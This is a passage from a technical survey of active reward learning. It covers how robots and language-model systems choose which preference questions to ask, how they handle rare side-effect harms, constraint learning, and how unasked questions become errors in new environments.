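| 10 | 21.74 | 22.51 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

When both mistakes were equally serious, the four methods did about equally well, because an accurate prediction then also leads to a good decision. As one mistake became more serious than the other, most of the improvement came from judging models by decision loss. When one was five times as serious, this reduced the excess from 16.07 to 2.43 per cent, and choosing patients by direction removed the remaining excess. When models were judged by squared error instead, choosing patients by direction made the result slightly worse at this ratio.

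### What carries over to a person's reward

A policy's return has the same form as a plan's cost, with the policy's visitation frequencies in place of the plan $w$ and each reward treated as a cost with its sign reversed. Boundaries therefore divide the possible reward functions into regions, each with its own best policy. On the food grid, the distance to the boundary between the two candidate routes is the estimated difference in reward between the apple and the corn, divided by √2.

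The distance can also be computed even when there are many policies. Liu and colleagues proved that the learner only has to compare the best policy with the neighbouring corners of $S$. For a robot that might start in any square, neighbouring policies differ in what the robot does in a single square. With 100 squares and four moves, the learner compares 300 policies instead of about $10^{60}$.

The analogy is weaker for training. A delivery firm can time the roads and calculate how much a wrong prediction delayed it. A person's reward never appears in the data, so a learner cannot calculate the decision loss even for past decisions. It can only average the loss over its posterior. The policy with the lowest average loss is also the best one for the average reward, which IDRL already uses. If the posterior is right, training on decision loss adds nothing.

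A learner doesn't need observed costs if it sees good decisions instead. In *Maximum Optimality Margin*, Sun, Liu and Li (2023) train a model using only the optimal plan in each past case, with a loss based on the conditions that make a plan optimal. This method is close to inverse reinforcement learning and has the same limitation, which is that the best plan alone doesn't show how much worse the others would have been.

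People can also rate outcomes directly. Wan and colleagues selected a model of human ratings by the quality of the decisions it led to. In their test, people rated language models' outputs from 1 to 5 on five tasks, such as summarising and translating, for 50 short texts. The system had to assign each task to one of four language models. It could use the strongest, ChatGPT-5, only once and each of the others at most twice. ChatGPT-5 averaged 5 on both summaries and translations, whereas DeepSeek averaged 4.83 on summaries and 2.16 on translations, so using ChatGPT-5 for a summary would gain very little.

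The learner chose among five candidate models of the ratings, based on averages of one to ten sampled texts per category. The method that combined decision loss with directional uncertainty led to the best assignments. The methods that used squared error predicted the ratings well but didn't settle on a candidate that gave the best assignment. This is direct evidence that accurate predictions of human ratings can lead to worse decisions, but the experiment was very small, and each label included ratings for all 20 combinations of task and language model.

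A comparison gives far less information than that. The distance to a boundary can show which situation to ask about, but the learner still has to choose which two behaviours to compare there. Liu recommends prioritising prompts where plausible models imply different actions for the system, not just different score scales.

Directional uncertainty also needs an adjustment when the learner asks for comparisons, because comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. One reward model might assign 2 to the apple and 1 to the corn, while another assigns 12 and 11. Both predict the same answers and lead to the same route, but their directions differ, with a score of 0.28. The learner would keep asking about a difference that no comparison could resolve. Subtracting each model's average reward from its rewards before computing the score would remove this difference.

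A delivery firm's choice of route doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, but a robot's policy affects which states it reaches. If the robot knows how its actions change its surroundings, it can calculate the visitation frequencies and use the same geometry. If it has to learn this as it goes, its current policy also determines which situations it encounters and can ask about. A robot that avoids the kitchen will rarely encounter choices there, even those close to a boundary. Liu notes that most of the theory covers single decisions, and that extending it to sequences raises new questions about exploration and incomplete feedback.

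## Directing questions at serious harm

A robot that brings corn instead of an apple slightly reduces its owner's enjoyment, but one that breaks an heirloom may destroy something the owner can never replace. A learner that ranks questions only by how uncertain it is may ask about the food and never about the heirloom, because people's worst losses often come from events to which the learner assigns a low probability.

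### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a cleaning robot can take a shortcut that gains 10 but knocks over an old vase, or a longer route that gains 2 and avoids the vase. The vase is probably worthless, but there is a chance $p$ that the owner values it at 500.

If $p$ is 1 per cent, the short cut is worth 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5 on average, so a robot that asks nothing will take it. If the robot asks first, it can take the short cut 99 times in 100 and the longer way otherwise, for an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92. The question is therefore worth 9.92 − 5 = 4.92.

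| Believed chance that the vase matters | Information gain from asking | Value of asking | Worst-case regret of the short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 4 | 492 |
| 1.6% | 0.12 bits | 7.87 | 492 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 4.92 | 492 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.492 | 492 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While $p$ is below 1.6 per cent, the short cut looks better and the value of asking is $492p$, the chance of a mistake times its size. Above that, the longer way looks better, so the robot would spare the vase without asking. Asking can then help only by revealing that the short cut is harmless, so its value falls as $p$ rises. A robot that ranked questions by how many bits of information they yield would put the question about the vase far below any question with two equally likely answers, even if the vase had a 1 per cent chance of being precious.

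The last column doesn't depend on the probability. If the vase could matter, the short cut might lose 492 compared with the longer way, while the longer way can lose at most 8. A robot that minimises worst-case regret therefore takes the longer way until it has asked. But if the robot is certain the vase is worthless, no method in the table gives it a reason to ask.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

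In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) guarantee safety without estimating $p$. They divide the features of the robot's surroundings into those it knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves everything in the last group alone until the person gives permission. It would therefore take the longer way past the vase by default, and the only benefit of asking is that it might get permission to take the short cut. The question is worth 7.92 at a 1 per cent chance of harm and slightly more at 0.1 per cent.

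A house has far too many features to ask about, so the robot first works out which permissions it could use. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and carpets, boxes and doors lie in its way. It finds the relevant features as follows:

1. Plan the best route as if it could change every unknown feature. This route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. Forbid crossing the carpet and plan again. The new route moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too.
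3. Forbid other combinations of the relevant features, planning again each time, until no new features appear.

The robot ends up with four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and one door. It does not need to ask about a third box or another door, because no set of answers would lead it to touch them.

It may still have too many questions. Suppose the robot knows a 20-minute route that disturbs nothing. Crossing the carpet would take 8 minutes. Opening the door would allow a route of 16 minutes, or 12 if the robot could also move the first box and 13 if it could also move the second. It may ask about only two features, all at once. For each pair, it looks for the answers under which it would most regret not having asked about a different pair:

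| Features asked about | What the person would in fact allow | Minutes needed | Minutes after the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | First box and door | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Carpet and first box | First box and door | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| First box and door | Carpet only | 20 | 8 | 12 |

No other pair does better than the carpet and the door, so the robot asks about those. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finds the set with the smallest worst-case regret, even though it doesn't check every possible set. They tested it on 1,500 simulated floors with ten carpets each. The algorithm's advantage over a greedy shortcut was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

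This method assumes that the robot already has a safe route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has none. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds an acceptable route or proves that none exists. Suppose both routes to the switch go through a door, but one then crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The person would allow the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. If the robot picks the most promising route and first asks for the permission it is most likely to get on that route, it asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 1.7 on average, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

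Their method scores each question by how far it is expected to advance either proof. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, it needed almost as few questions as the best possible plan. Computing each question in that plan took about 41 seconds on the largest floors.

Both methods need a list of features that the person and the robot understand in the same way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers robots without such a list, like one that pushes a box over a rug because its model of the task doesn't include the rug.

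### Asking where the plausible loss is largest

Sometimes the danger comes from how the robot does the task itself, as when a car changes lanes. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the situations where the robot's policy could plausibly lose the most. They use value at risk, a measure from finance. A policy's 95 per cent value at risk is the loss that it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The learner repeats these steps:

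1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior and compute the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each state, calculate how much this policy would lose from there under every reward function drawn. Sort the losses and take the 95th percentile.
3. Ask an expert what to do in the state where this figure is highest.
4. Update the posterior, and stop once the figure is below a chosen limit in every state.

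Dividing each loss by the best possible return turns the limit into a percentage. A designer can then tell the robot to keep asking questions until it is confident of achieving, say, 95 per cent of the best return.

On simulated grids with 64 squares and 48 features, this method reduced the policy's loss faster than random questions or questions about the states where the expert's action was hardest to predict. On a grid with barriers, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst loss below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also had the robot show a path from the riskiest state and ask which parts were bad. A method based on information gain learned more from each question of this kind but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for value at risk.

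They then taught a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table, using simulated demonstrations. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the riskiest one. Over 100 trials, its placements were more accurate than with random questions, and the 95 per cent figure was on average higher than the robot's actual worst error.

A percentile does not reflect losses rarer than its cut-off. In the short-cut example, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of losing 492 and otherwise loses nothing, so its 95 per cent value at risk is zero. It would stop asking and break the vase. At the 99.5 per cent level, the value at risk would be 492, so the designer has to set the level by the rarest harm they want the robot to ask about. The robot must also draw enough reward functions to include that harm. If the harm has a 0.1 per cent chance, 200 independent draws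 will miss it 82 per cent of the time.

Like other scores based on regret, value at risk can miss a bad choice further along the path. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, a robot makes two choices in a row. The first is between options worth +2 and −2, and the second is between options worth +10 and −10. The robot doesn't know which option is which. Without discounting, it could lose 24 from the first state and 20 from the second, so it asks about the first choice. But 20 of the 24 comes from the second choice. If half of all runs start in each state, the average loss is 11. An answer about the first choice reduces it to 10, and an answer about the second reduces it to 1.

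PAC-EIG avoids this problem because it scores each choice by the loss from that choice alone, though Bajgar and colleagues still consider value at risk a strong option.

A robot can also use value at risk without asking the expert any questions. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a robot had seen one demonstration on a grid, which did not show how bad the red squares were. Adjusting its policy to lower the 99 per cent value at risk made it avoid the red squares, whereas the policy for the most probable reward took more risk. This method is useful when the expert is unavailable, although the robot may avoid harmless squares.

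### Showing people dangers that have not happened

A learner that can ask only about its own past behaviour has to drive off a cliff before it can ask whether that was bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the learner invent the behaviour instead. It first learns a model that predicts what would happen after any sequence of actions. It then uses this model to construct four types of example, and a person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral:

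- behaviour on which several reward models disagree;
- behaviour that the current reward model rates highest, which exposes things it overrates;
- behaviour that it rates lowest, which provides examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

The method is called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization. It doesn't calculate value of information, partly because the learner may not know where the robot will work. The four types are rough substitutes for that calculation.

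In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It trained in the corner farthest from the trap but later had to start in the corner nearest to it. Learners that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their robots ended up in it 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its robot never entered the trap. At first its reward model wrongly rated going past the goal above reaching it, but the highest-rated examples revealed this mistake before the robot moved. In a car-racing game, leaving out the lowest-rated examples hurt performance most, because the car seldom left the road in the other examples.

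The users in these tests were simulated, and Reddy and colleagues designed the trap test so that invented behaviour would help. When the robot's conditions matched those in training, ReQueST did no better than the other learners and sometimes did worse. Invented scenes can also be hard to judge. In the racing game, the method worked best when every example showed something the car could really do, but in the trap test it needed the option of placing the robot anywhere.

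Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people. The robot had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the learner could model it. Others spent 10 hours watching invented clips and drawing a curve for each, rating how good each moment was. The second round of clips showed behaviour that the reward model rated highest or lowest.

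This training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, including the contractors' own while exploring, than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed at least 900 falls to learn to avoid the edge. But the ordinary learner collected all three apples, while ReQueST averaged two. Removing the recordings of falls from the training data did not make the robot less safe, so it could learn to avoid falls without seeing examples of them.

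This comparison shows the benefit of practising in a learned model, but it doesn't show how much the choice of clips contributed. The form of the answers clearly mattered. When people only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the robot barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating any.

Rahtz and colleagues point out that people must be able to recognise a danger when they see it, and that some dangers come without warning. For example, if a robot is holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the robot lets go.

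### Learning a limit when the goal is known

In many tasks the designer can state the goal exactly but not what people will tolerate on the way. A cookie manufacturer can calculate the calories in any recipe but must run tests to find out whether customers like it. The maker of a self-driving car can measure travel time but has to ask passengers what feels safe. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, treat this as a search for the best acceptable option:

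$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\theta^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi^{\top}x\le 0$$

The vector $x$ lists an option's features. The learner knows the goal weights $\theta$ but not the constraint weights $\phi$. An option is unacceptable if its constraint value $\phi^{\top}x$ is above zero. Each test of an option gives this value plus a random error.

Most options don't need an exact answer. Let $l(x)$ and $u(x)$ be the lowest and highest plausible constraint values of an option, and let $\bar r$ be the best goal score among the options already known to be acceptable. The learner only has to consider the uncertain set:

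$$\mathcal{U}=\{x:\;l(x)\le 0<u(x)\ \text{ and }\ \theta^{\top}x>\bar r\}$$

If passengers accept a way of driving that takes 10 minutes, the learner can ignore all slower ones, even if their comfort is uncertain. It can also drop any that are clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. The options that remain form the set $\mathcal{U}$. In each round, the method, adaptive constraint learning (ACOL), chooses the tests that most reduce the largest uncertainty in $\mathcal{U}$, and it stops when $\mathcal{U}$ is empty.

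Lindner and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average number of tests, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. If the errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the learner may be wrong with probability $\delta$, then under the best possible division of the tests

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\;\ge\;2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{x:\;\theta^{\top}x\,\ge\,\theta^{\top}x^*}\;\frac{x^{\top}A(\lambda)^{-1}x}{(\phi^{\top}x)^2}$$

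where $\lambda$ and $A(\lambda)$ have the same meaning as in the bound for finding the best option. That bound divides by the squared gap between two options, while this one divides by an option's squared distance from the limit. Options that are worse than $x^*$ at the goal do not appear in the maximum at all.

Suppose there are ten ways of driving, and testing one gives no information about the others. The fastest breaks the limit by 0.2. The second fastest stays within it by 0.4, so it is the right choice. The best plan is to use four fifths of the tests on the fastest and the rest on the second fastest, which gives a bound of about 133 tests at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing the tests equally among all ten raises the bound to about 1,060.

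ACOL cannot match this ideal exactly, because it starts without information about which options are better than $x^*$. In the hardest problems, its guarantee is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. To measure how well ACOL avoids irrelevant questions, Lindner and colleagues built a problem with one option just inside the limit, one just outside it, and others that were acceptable but useless for the goal. ACOL needed no more tests as they added useless options, each with its own feature, while learners that tested all the options equally or tried to learn every constraint value equally well needed increasingly many.

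Lindner and colleagues then used a driving simulator with a list of ready-made controllers. The goal was to keep a set speed, and the constraint combined rules such as staying in lane and keeping away from other cars. Each simulated answer indicated only whether a controller was acceptable. ACOL needed fewer answers than the other methods with guarantees, but it still needed about 100,000, mostly because its confidence intervals were very wide. When the researchers set the width by trial and error, about 1,000 answers were enough, though that would still be a lot to ask of one passenger. Above a certain width, the learner always found the right controller in their tests, but it no longer had a guarantee.

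The learner could test unacceptable controllers, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a simpler problem, a learner that tried only options it already knew to be acceptable needed many more tests.

### Limits and penalties in a changed scene

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for breaking the rules. Lindner and colleagues compared the two approaches by changing the driving scene. In one scene the car had to pull over, and the penalty that had worked before was so strong that the car never did. In another, three vehicles blocked the road, and the same penalty was too weak to stop the car from trying to drive between them to keep up its speed. With the rules as a constraint, which needed no adjustment, the car pulled over in the first scene and stopped in the second.

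A penalty must outweigh what the robot could gain by breaking the rule, and that gain changes with the task. A penalty of 500 protects the vase from a robot that would gain 10, but not from one that would gain 1,000. Lindner and colleagues also searched for the best penalty for each scene separately. The weakest penalty that kept the car within the limit still gave a worse result than the constraint.

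The comparison appears to have used the simulator's own driving rules, not rules that ACOL had learned. It is evidence about how to represent what people want, but a constraint learned from answers could still be wrong in a new scene. A strict limit also rules out trade-offs that people would accept, such as crossing a lane marking to avoid a child, which most drivers would do.

### How much attention remote dangers deserve

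Worst-case questioning can waste a lot of a person's time. Suppose a house contains 1,000 objects like the vase, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 500. The robot's worst-case regret is 492 for each object. If each question carries a penalty of 1, asking about all of them adds a total penalty of 1,000 and prevents an average loss of only 0.492.

The probabilities may be guesses, though, and a learner has the least evidence to correct them when the harm is rare. If the true chance is 1 per cent but the robot estimates it at one in a million, it will value the question at 0.0005 instead of 4.92.

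The designer's definition of the worst case also matters. If a storm might destroy the vase whatever the robot does, that loss largely determines every policy's lowest possible return but cancels out of the regret. Regan and Boutilier found that choosing policies by minimax regret led to much lower true regret than choosing them to maximize the lowest possible return.

Zhang and colleagues tested their worst-case questions when the person gave each permission with a known probability. If permission was very unlikely, asking rarely helped, so it hardly mattered how the robot chose its questions. If permission was almost certain, the greedy shortcut did as well as the worst-case questions. Between these extremes, the worst-case questions gave lower expected regret, even though they were designed to guard against the worst case rather than to improve the average.

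A designer can use expected loss without knowing the exact probability. With a penalty of 1 per question, the robot should ask about the vase if the chance that it matters is above 1/492, or about 0.2 per cent. Records of similar objects can help the designer judge whether it is. If none of 1,500 comparable objects mattered, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 0.2 per cent.

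Without such records, the designer can set a minimum probability for any harm that would be hard to undo. At a minimum of 0.3 per cent, the question about the vase is worth about 1.5, and the robot asks even if its own estimate of the probability is zero. For an object worth 20, the question is worth only 0.04 at the same minimum, so the robot doesn't ask about every cup. The minimum can only apply to harms that the reward model can represent.

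## How an unasked question becomes an error in a new environment

A reward model can include the pear on the food grid and still be wrong about its value, because the robot never asked about it. While a wall blocks the way to the pear, the mistake does no harm. If someone removes the wall, the robot has to decide whether to go for the pear, and its estimate of the pear's value isn't based on any answer.

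### From a skipped question to a wrong turn

The error develops in four steps:

1. The learner skips a question because the answer cannot affect any current choice, as with the pear on the food grid.
2. The reward model still holds a number for the skipped state. This may be the prior mean, which is the learner's starting guess, or an extrapolation from answers about other states.
3. The environment or the task changes, and the policies now worth considering differ in how often they visit that state.
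4. The system plans with the number as if a person had supplied it.

The visitation frequencies determine how much harm this can do. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ the best policy for it in the new environment, and $\pi^*$ the policy that is truly best there. If $f'$ and $G'$ are the frequencies and returns in the new environment, then

$$G'(\pi^*)-G'(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_s\big[f'^{\,\pi^*}(s)-f'^{\,\hat\pi}(s)\big]\,\big[r(s)-\hat r(s)\big]$$

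because $\hat\pi$ looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$. For the pear, the difference in visits was zero while the wall stood and can be one afterwards. The error itself has not changed.

Suppose someone values the apple at 3 and the pear at 1. The robot has asked for one rating of the apple and estimates its value at 3, with a variance of 0.8. It has never asked about the pear, so its estimate is still the prior, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 9. With the wall gone, a new route collects the pear instead of the apple and is otherwise the same. The robot compares 5 with 3, takes the new route and loses 2 on every trip. The earlier answers don't contradict the estimate of 5, so checking the reward model against them would not reveal the mistake.

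### What the average leaves out

In the robot's posterior, the pear is worth an estimated 2 more than the apple. The variance of that difference is 9 + 0.8 = 9.8, so its standard deviation is about 3.1, which leaves a 26 per cent chance that the pear is worth less. If ratings have an error variance of 1, asking the person to rate the pear would raise the value of the robot's choice by 0.40 on average. A second rating of the apple would raise it by less than 0.001. If the person rated the pear at 1, the pear's estimated value would fall from 5 to 1.4 and the robot would stay on the apple route.

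Much of the damage therefore comes from keeping the average reward but discarding its uncertainty. Lindner and colleagues' IDRL, for example, ends by planning for the average reward alone. If a designer saves only that average, a 5 based on no answers looks the same as a 5 based on twenty. If the designer also saves the variances, the robot can detect that its new plan depends on something it never asked about.

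The uncertainty helps only if the robot can act on it. With a penalty of 1 per question, an improvement of 0.40 per trip doesn't justify asking for one trip, but it does for three. If the person is away, going for the pear is the right gamble for a robot maximizing average return, as long as its prior is sound, though the gamble happens to fail for the person in the example.

The prior is often little more than a convention. Lindner and colleagues' Gaussian process starts every reward at a mean of zero. If the robot's prior mean for the pear were 0 instead of 5, with the same variance, it would ignore the new route. Someone who valued the pear at 5 would then lose 2 on every trip, and might never find out because the robot would never bring a pear. Under the posterior, the pear would have a 17 per cent chance of being better, which is again a reason to ask.

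Extrapolation can make the warning weaker than it should be. Suppose the reward model uses a correlation of 0.8 between how much a person likes apples and how much they like pears. One rating of the apple then cuts the pear's variance from 9 to 4.4, even though the person has said nothing about pears. If the estimates are still 3 and 5, the chance that the pear is worse falls from 26 to 13 per cent. If this person's tastes in apples and pears are unrelated, the robot's added confidence is unjustified.

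A robot that learns from demonstrations can have the same gap without choosing it. No expert can show what a pear is worth while a wall blocks every route to it. Villin and colleagues count such unreachable states among the hidden parts of the reward that leave an error however many demonstrations the learner collects. That error is the second term in their limit on the loss in a new environment after $N$ demonstrations:

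$$\frac{C}{N}+g_{\perp}B^2$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. $C$ grows with the number of independent parts of the reward that the training environments reveal. $B$ is the largest size that the reward weights may have, and $g_{\perp}$ measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on the parts that stayed hidden. A robot that asks questions could have learned about the pear with the wall still standing, and skipped it to save the person's time.

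### When good behaviour carries over

A changed environment doesn't always expose a gap. Wilde and colleagues tested whether a learner's performance in one driving scene predicts its performance in others. They created five new scenes by changing the other car's starting position. For each of 40 simulated users, they generated 200 estimates of the user's weights and planned a path for each one. They then compared the path error in the new scenes with the path error and weight error from the original scene. Weight error is how far the estimated weights point away from the true ones.

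| Task | What the features describe | Correlation of original path error with new path error | Correlation of weight error with new path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Speed, heading, lane position, distance to the other car | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Extended Driver | The same, plus others such as acceleration | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile | Time, and length of path in each of 18 areas | none | none |

In Driver, a straight-line fit on path error explains about 85 per cent of the variation in later error, while one on weight error explains about 8 per cent. Nearly exact estimates, with a weight error below 0.01, led to the best path in every scene. Larger weight errors sometimes led to good driving and sometimes to bad.

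Decision-relevant learning can carry over to a new environment when the same features matter everywhere. A car that has learned how a passenger weighs speed against distance from other cars can apply that trade-off wherever the other car starts. In Mobile, however, each weight belongs to one part of a building. A route between one pair of points gives little information about areas that only another route would cross, so neither error in the first task predicted the path error in the next. The food grid resembles Mobile, since a rating of the apple gives no information about the pear unless the designer links them.

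The test is limited as evidence about how to choose questions. Wilde and colleagues drew their estimates without regard to how a learner might have reached them, so they compared two measures of error rather than two ways of choosing questions. The test also changed the environment only mildly, by moving one car.

A theoretical result is consistent with the difference between Driver and Mobile. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that a reward learned from one expert in one environment cannot transfer exactly to every nearby environment, however small the change in dynamics, unless the designer restricts the set of possible rewards. One such restriction is to describe the reward with a few features that recur in every environment.

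Lindner and colleagues give reuse as one reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. IDRL gives up part of that advantage because its reward model is reliable mainly where its candidate policies differ. They acknowledge that IDRL might not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and suggest that a future version could aim for good policies across a distribution of environments.

### Low error on the data, high regret afterwards

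A gap in the preference data can matter even if the environment stays the same, because a policy trained on a learned reward can drift to states that nobody gave answers about. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) examines when a low average error on the data still allows high regret. This depends on whether one fixes the data or the error first.

Suppose the data cover every state, and no state makes up less than a share $p$ of them. If the average error is $\epsilon$, the error in any one state is at most $\epsilon/p$, and regret over $H$ steps is at most $2H\epsilon/p$. For example, with 100 states in equal shares and an average error of 0.001, the error in any one state is at most 0.1, and regret over four steps is at most 0.8. For fixed data of this kind, a low enough average error guarantees low regret.

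If the average error is fixed at 0.001 and only one example in 10,000 involves the pear, the error about the pear can be as large as 10, which is more than enough to send the robot the wrong way. Fluri and colleagues proved that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions, including realistic ones, under which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. They also showed that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for straying from its starting point, as is common with language models.

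When a learner skips questions, the answers it collects are concentrated by design on a few states, and a test drawn from the same states will be easy to pass.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows how the uncertainty can help. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, the error in the usual estimate of the weights, the one that best fits the comparisons, shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The paper's measure of error ignores any difference between options that the comparisons never tested. If no comparison involved the pear, an error of 4 about the pear would add nothing to this measure.

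They constructed a problem with four options in which a system that acts on this estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. In the same problem, if the system instead picks the policy with the best worst case among the plausible weights, its loss shrinks at about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Choosing this way amounts to subtracting a penalty from each policy's estimated value, with a larger penalty when the data provide less information about that policy.

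In the pear example, subtracting two standard deviations reduces the apple from 3 to 1.2 and the pear from 5 to −1, so the robot stays with the apple. If the person values the pear at 5, this caution would lose 2. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee reflects that risk, because its limit on the loss grows as the data provide less information about the best policy. If the best policy depends on something the learner never asked about, caution gives little protection against missing that policy.

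### Measurements of recent reward models

To test for the blind spot directly, researchers would train reward models that differ only in which questions the learner asked, then compare them in familiar and unfamiliar settings. Most published comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the questions. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out that benchmarks ranking existing reward models do not control for differences in training data.

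*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models against ten kinds of perturbation. On chat prompts, all ten had statistically significant effects on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but only six did on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. The two models also differ in size and underlying language model, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the choice of training questions.

A reward model's form also affects how it generalises, even when the training questions are identical. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model. Explicit models have an added part that outputs a score, while implicit models derive the score from the probabilities that the language model gives to words. The implicit models generalised worse to new wording but as well or better to new subjects.

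*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) varied the prompts used to train instruction-following models rather than reward models. Models trained on prompts from a different distribution lost an average of 73 per cent of comparisons against models trained on matching prompts. They lost 87 per cent when the training prompts came from a different group of users, and 88 per cent when they came from a different region.

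*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the choice of questions. The researchers collected answers from 30 language models to each of about 60,000 prompts. Each selection rule picked two answers per prompt, another language model judged which was better, and a new reward model learned from those judgments. The prompts, the pool of answers and the judge stayed the same, so the main difference was which pairs each rule picked. The researchers tested each reward model on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

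Two of the rules look for the best answer, much as a decision-relevant learner would. Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions and compares the answers that each rates highest. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating its rivals, and pairs it with the rival most likely to beat it. InfoMax, by contrast, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, regardless of quality. DRTS and DeltaUCB are Melikidze and colleagues' own rules, and look for pairs with a large difference in quality. The judge's scores run from 1 to 5:

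| Selection rule | Average score of preferred answer | Average score of rejected answer | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.339 |

The rules designed to find the best answer found good ones, but they produced reward models about 0.05 worse than random choice did. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of 0.02 or more as significant. They attribute the result to the weak, noisy signal from comparing two strong answers. Lack of coverage may also contribute, since a reward model trained almost entirely on excellent answers has little evidence about poor ones.

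It is less certain that DRTS and DeltaUCB do better than random choice. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated those two rules with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single figure for random choice. They did not report repeated runs for the rules that did worst.

This experiment still doesn't show that the deficit comes from a change of setting. Melikidze and colleagues did not test the same reward models on fresh comparisons from the original prompts, so the models might have done worse there too. The labels came from a language model, whose preferences may differ from people's.

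*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo et al., 2024) trained models on selections from about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, and tested them on other Reddit summaries and on summaries of news articles. A selection rule that favoured uncertain comparisons and varied prompts needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random choice to do equally well on Reddit, and 68 per cent fewer on news. A rule based on uncertainty alone did better than random choice on news but not on Reddit.

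So the choice of questions can matter more in an unfamiliar setting than a test in the familiar one would suggest. But both rules are forms of whole-reward learning, and Melo and colleagues didn't test a rule based on decisions. They measured how well the models predicted people's answers, but didn't train a policy.

The choice of questions doesn't always matter. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), one rule for actively choosing questions gave little or no benefit over choosing them at random when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this partly to what the models had learned before they were trained on preferences. If a model starts with a good guess about a preference, not asking about it does less harm.

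In robotics, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a learner that works in a single environment and asks people to compare small variations on its current best behaviour. In simulation, the learner stopped finding informative questions after about eight, and the correlation between its learned reward and the true one was around 0.6. With 25 participants who answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.51 for carrying objects over a table and 0.38 for choosing delivery routes. Tung and colleagues explain that the learner could get feedback only on features present in its environment.

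That is probably only part of the reason, because the same learner did about as well as before when they gave it randomly varied environments in simulation. Asking only about behaviour close to the current policy seems to have limited it too. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, also tested learned rewards in new environments. The learner that designed its own scenes did better there than earlier methods.

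None of these experiments compares a rule like IDRL with whole-reward learning by measuring regret both in the environment where the learner asked its questions and in a new one. Lindner and colleagues' simulated grids would suit this test because their walls are already placed at random. A researcher could redraw the walls after the last question and let each learner plan again, first with the average reward alone and then with the full posterior and permission to ask one more question.

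## Choosing questions for environments not yet met

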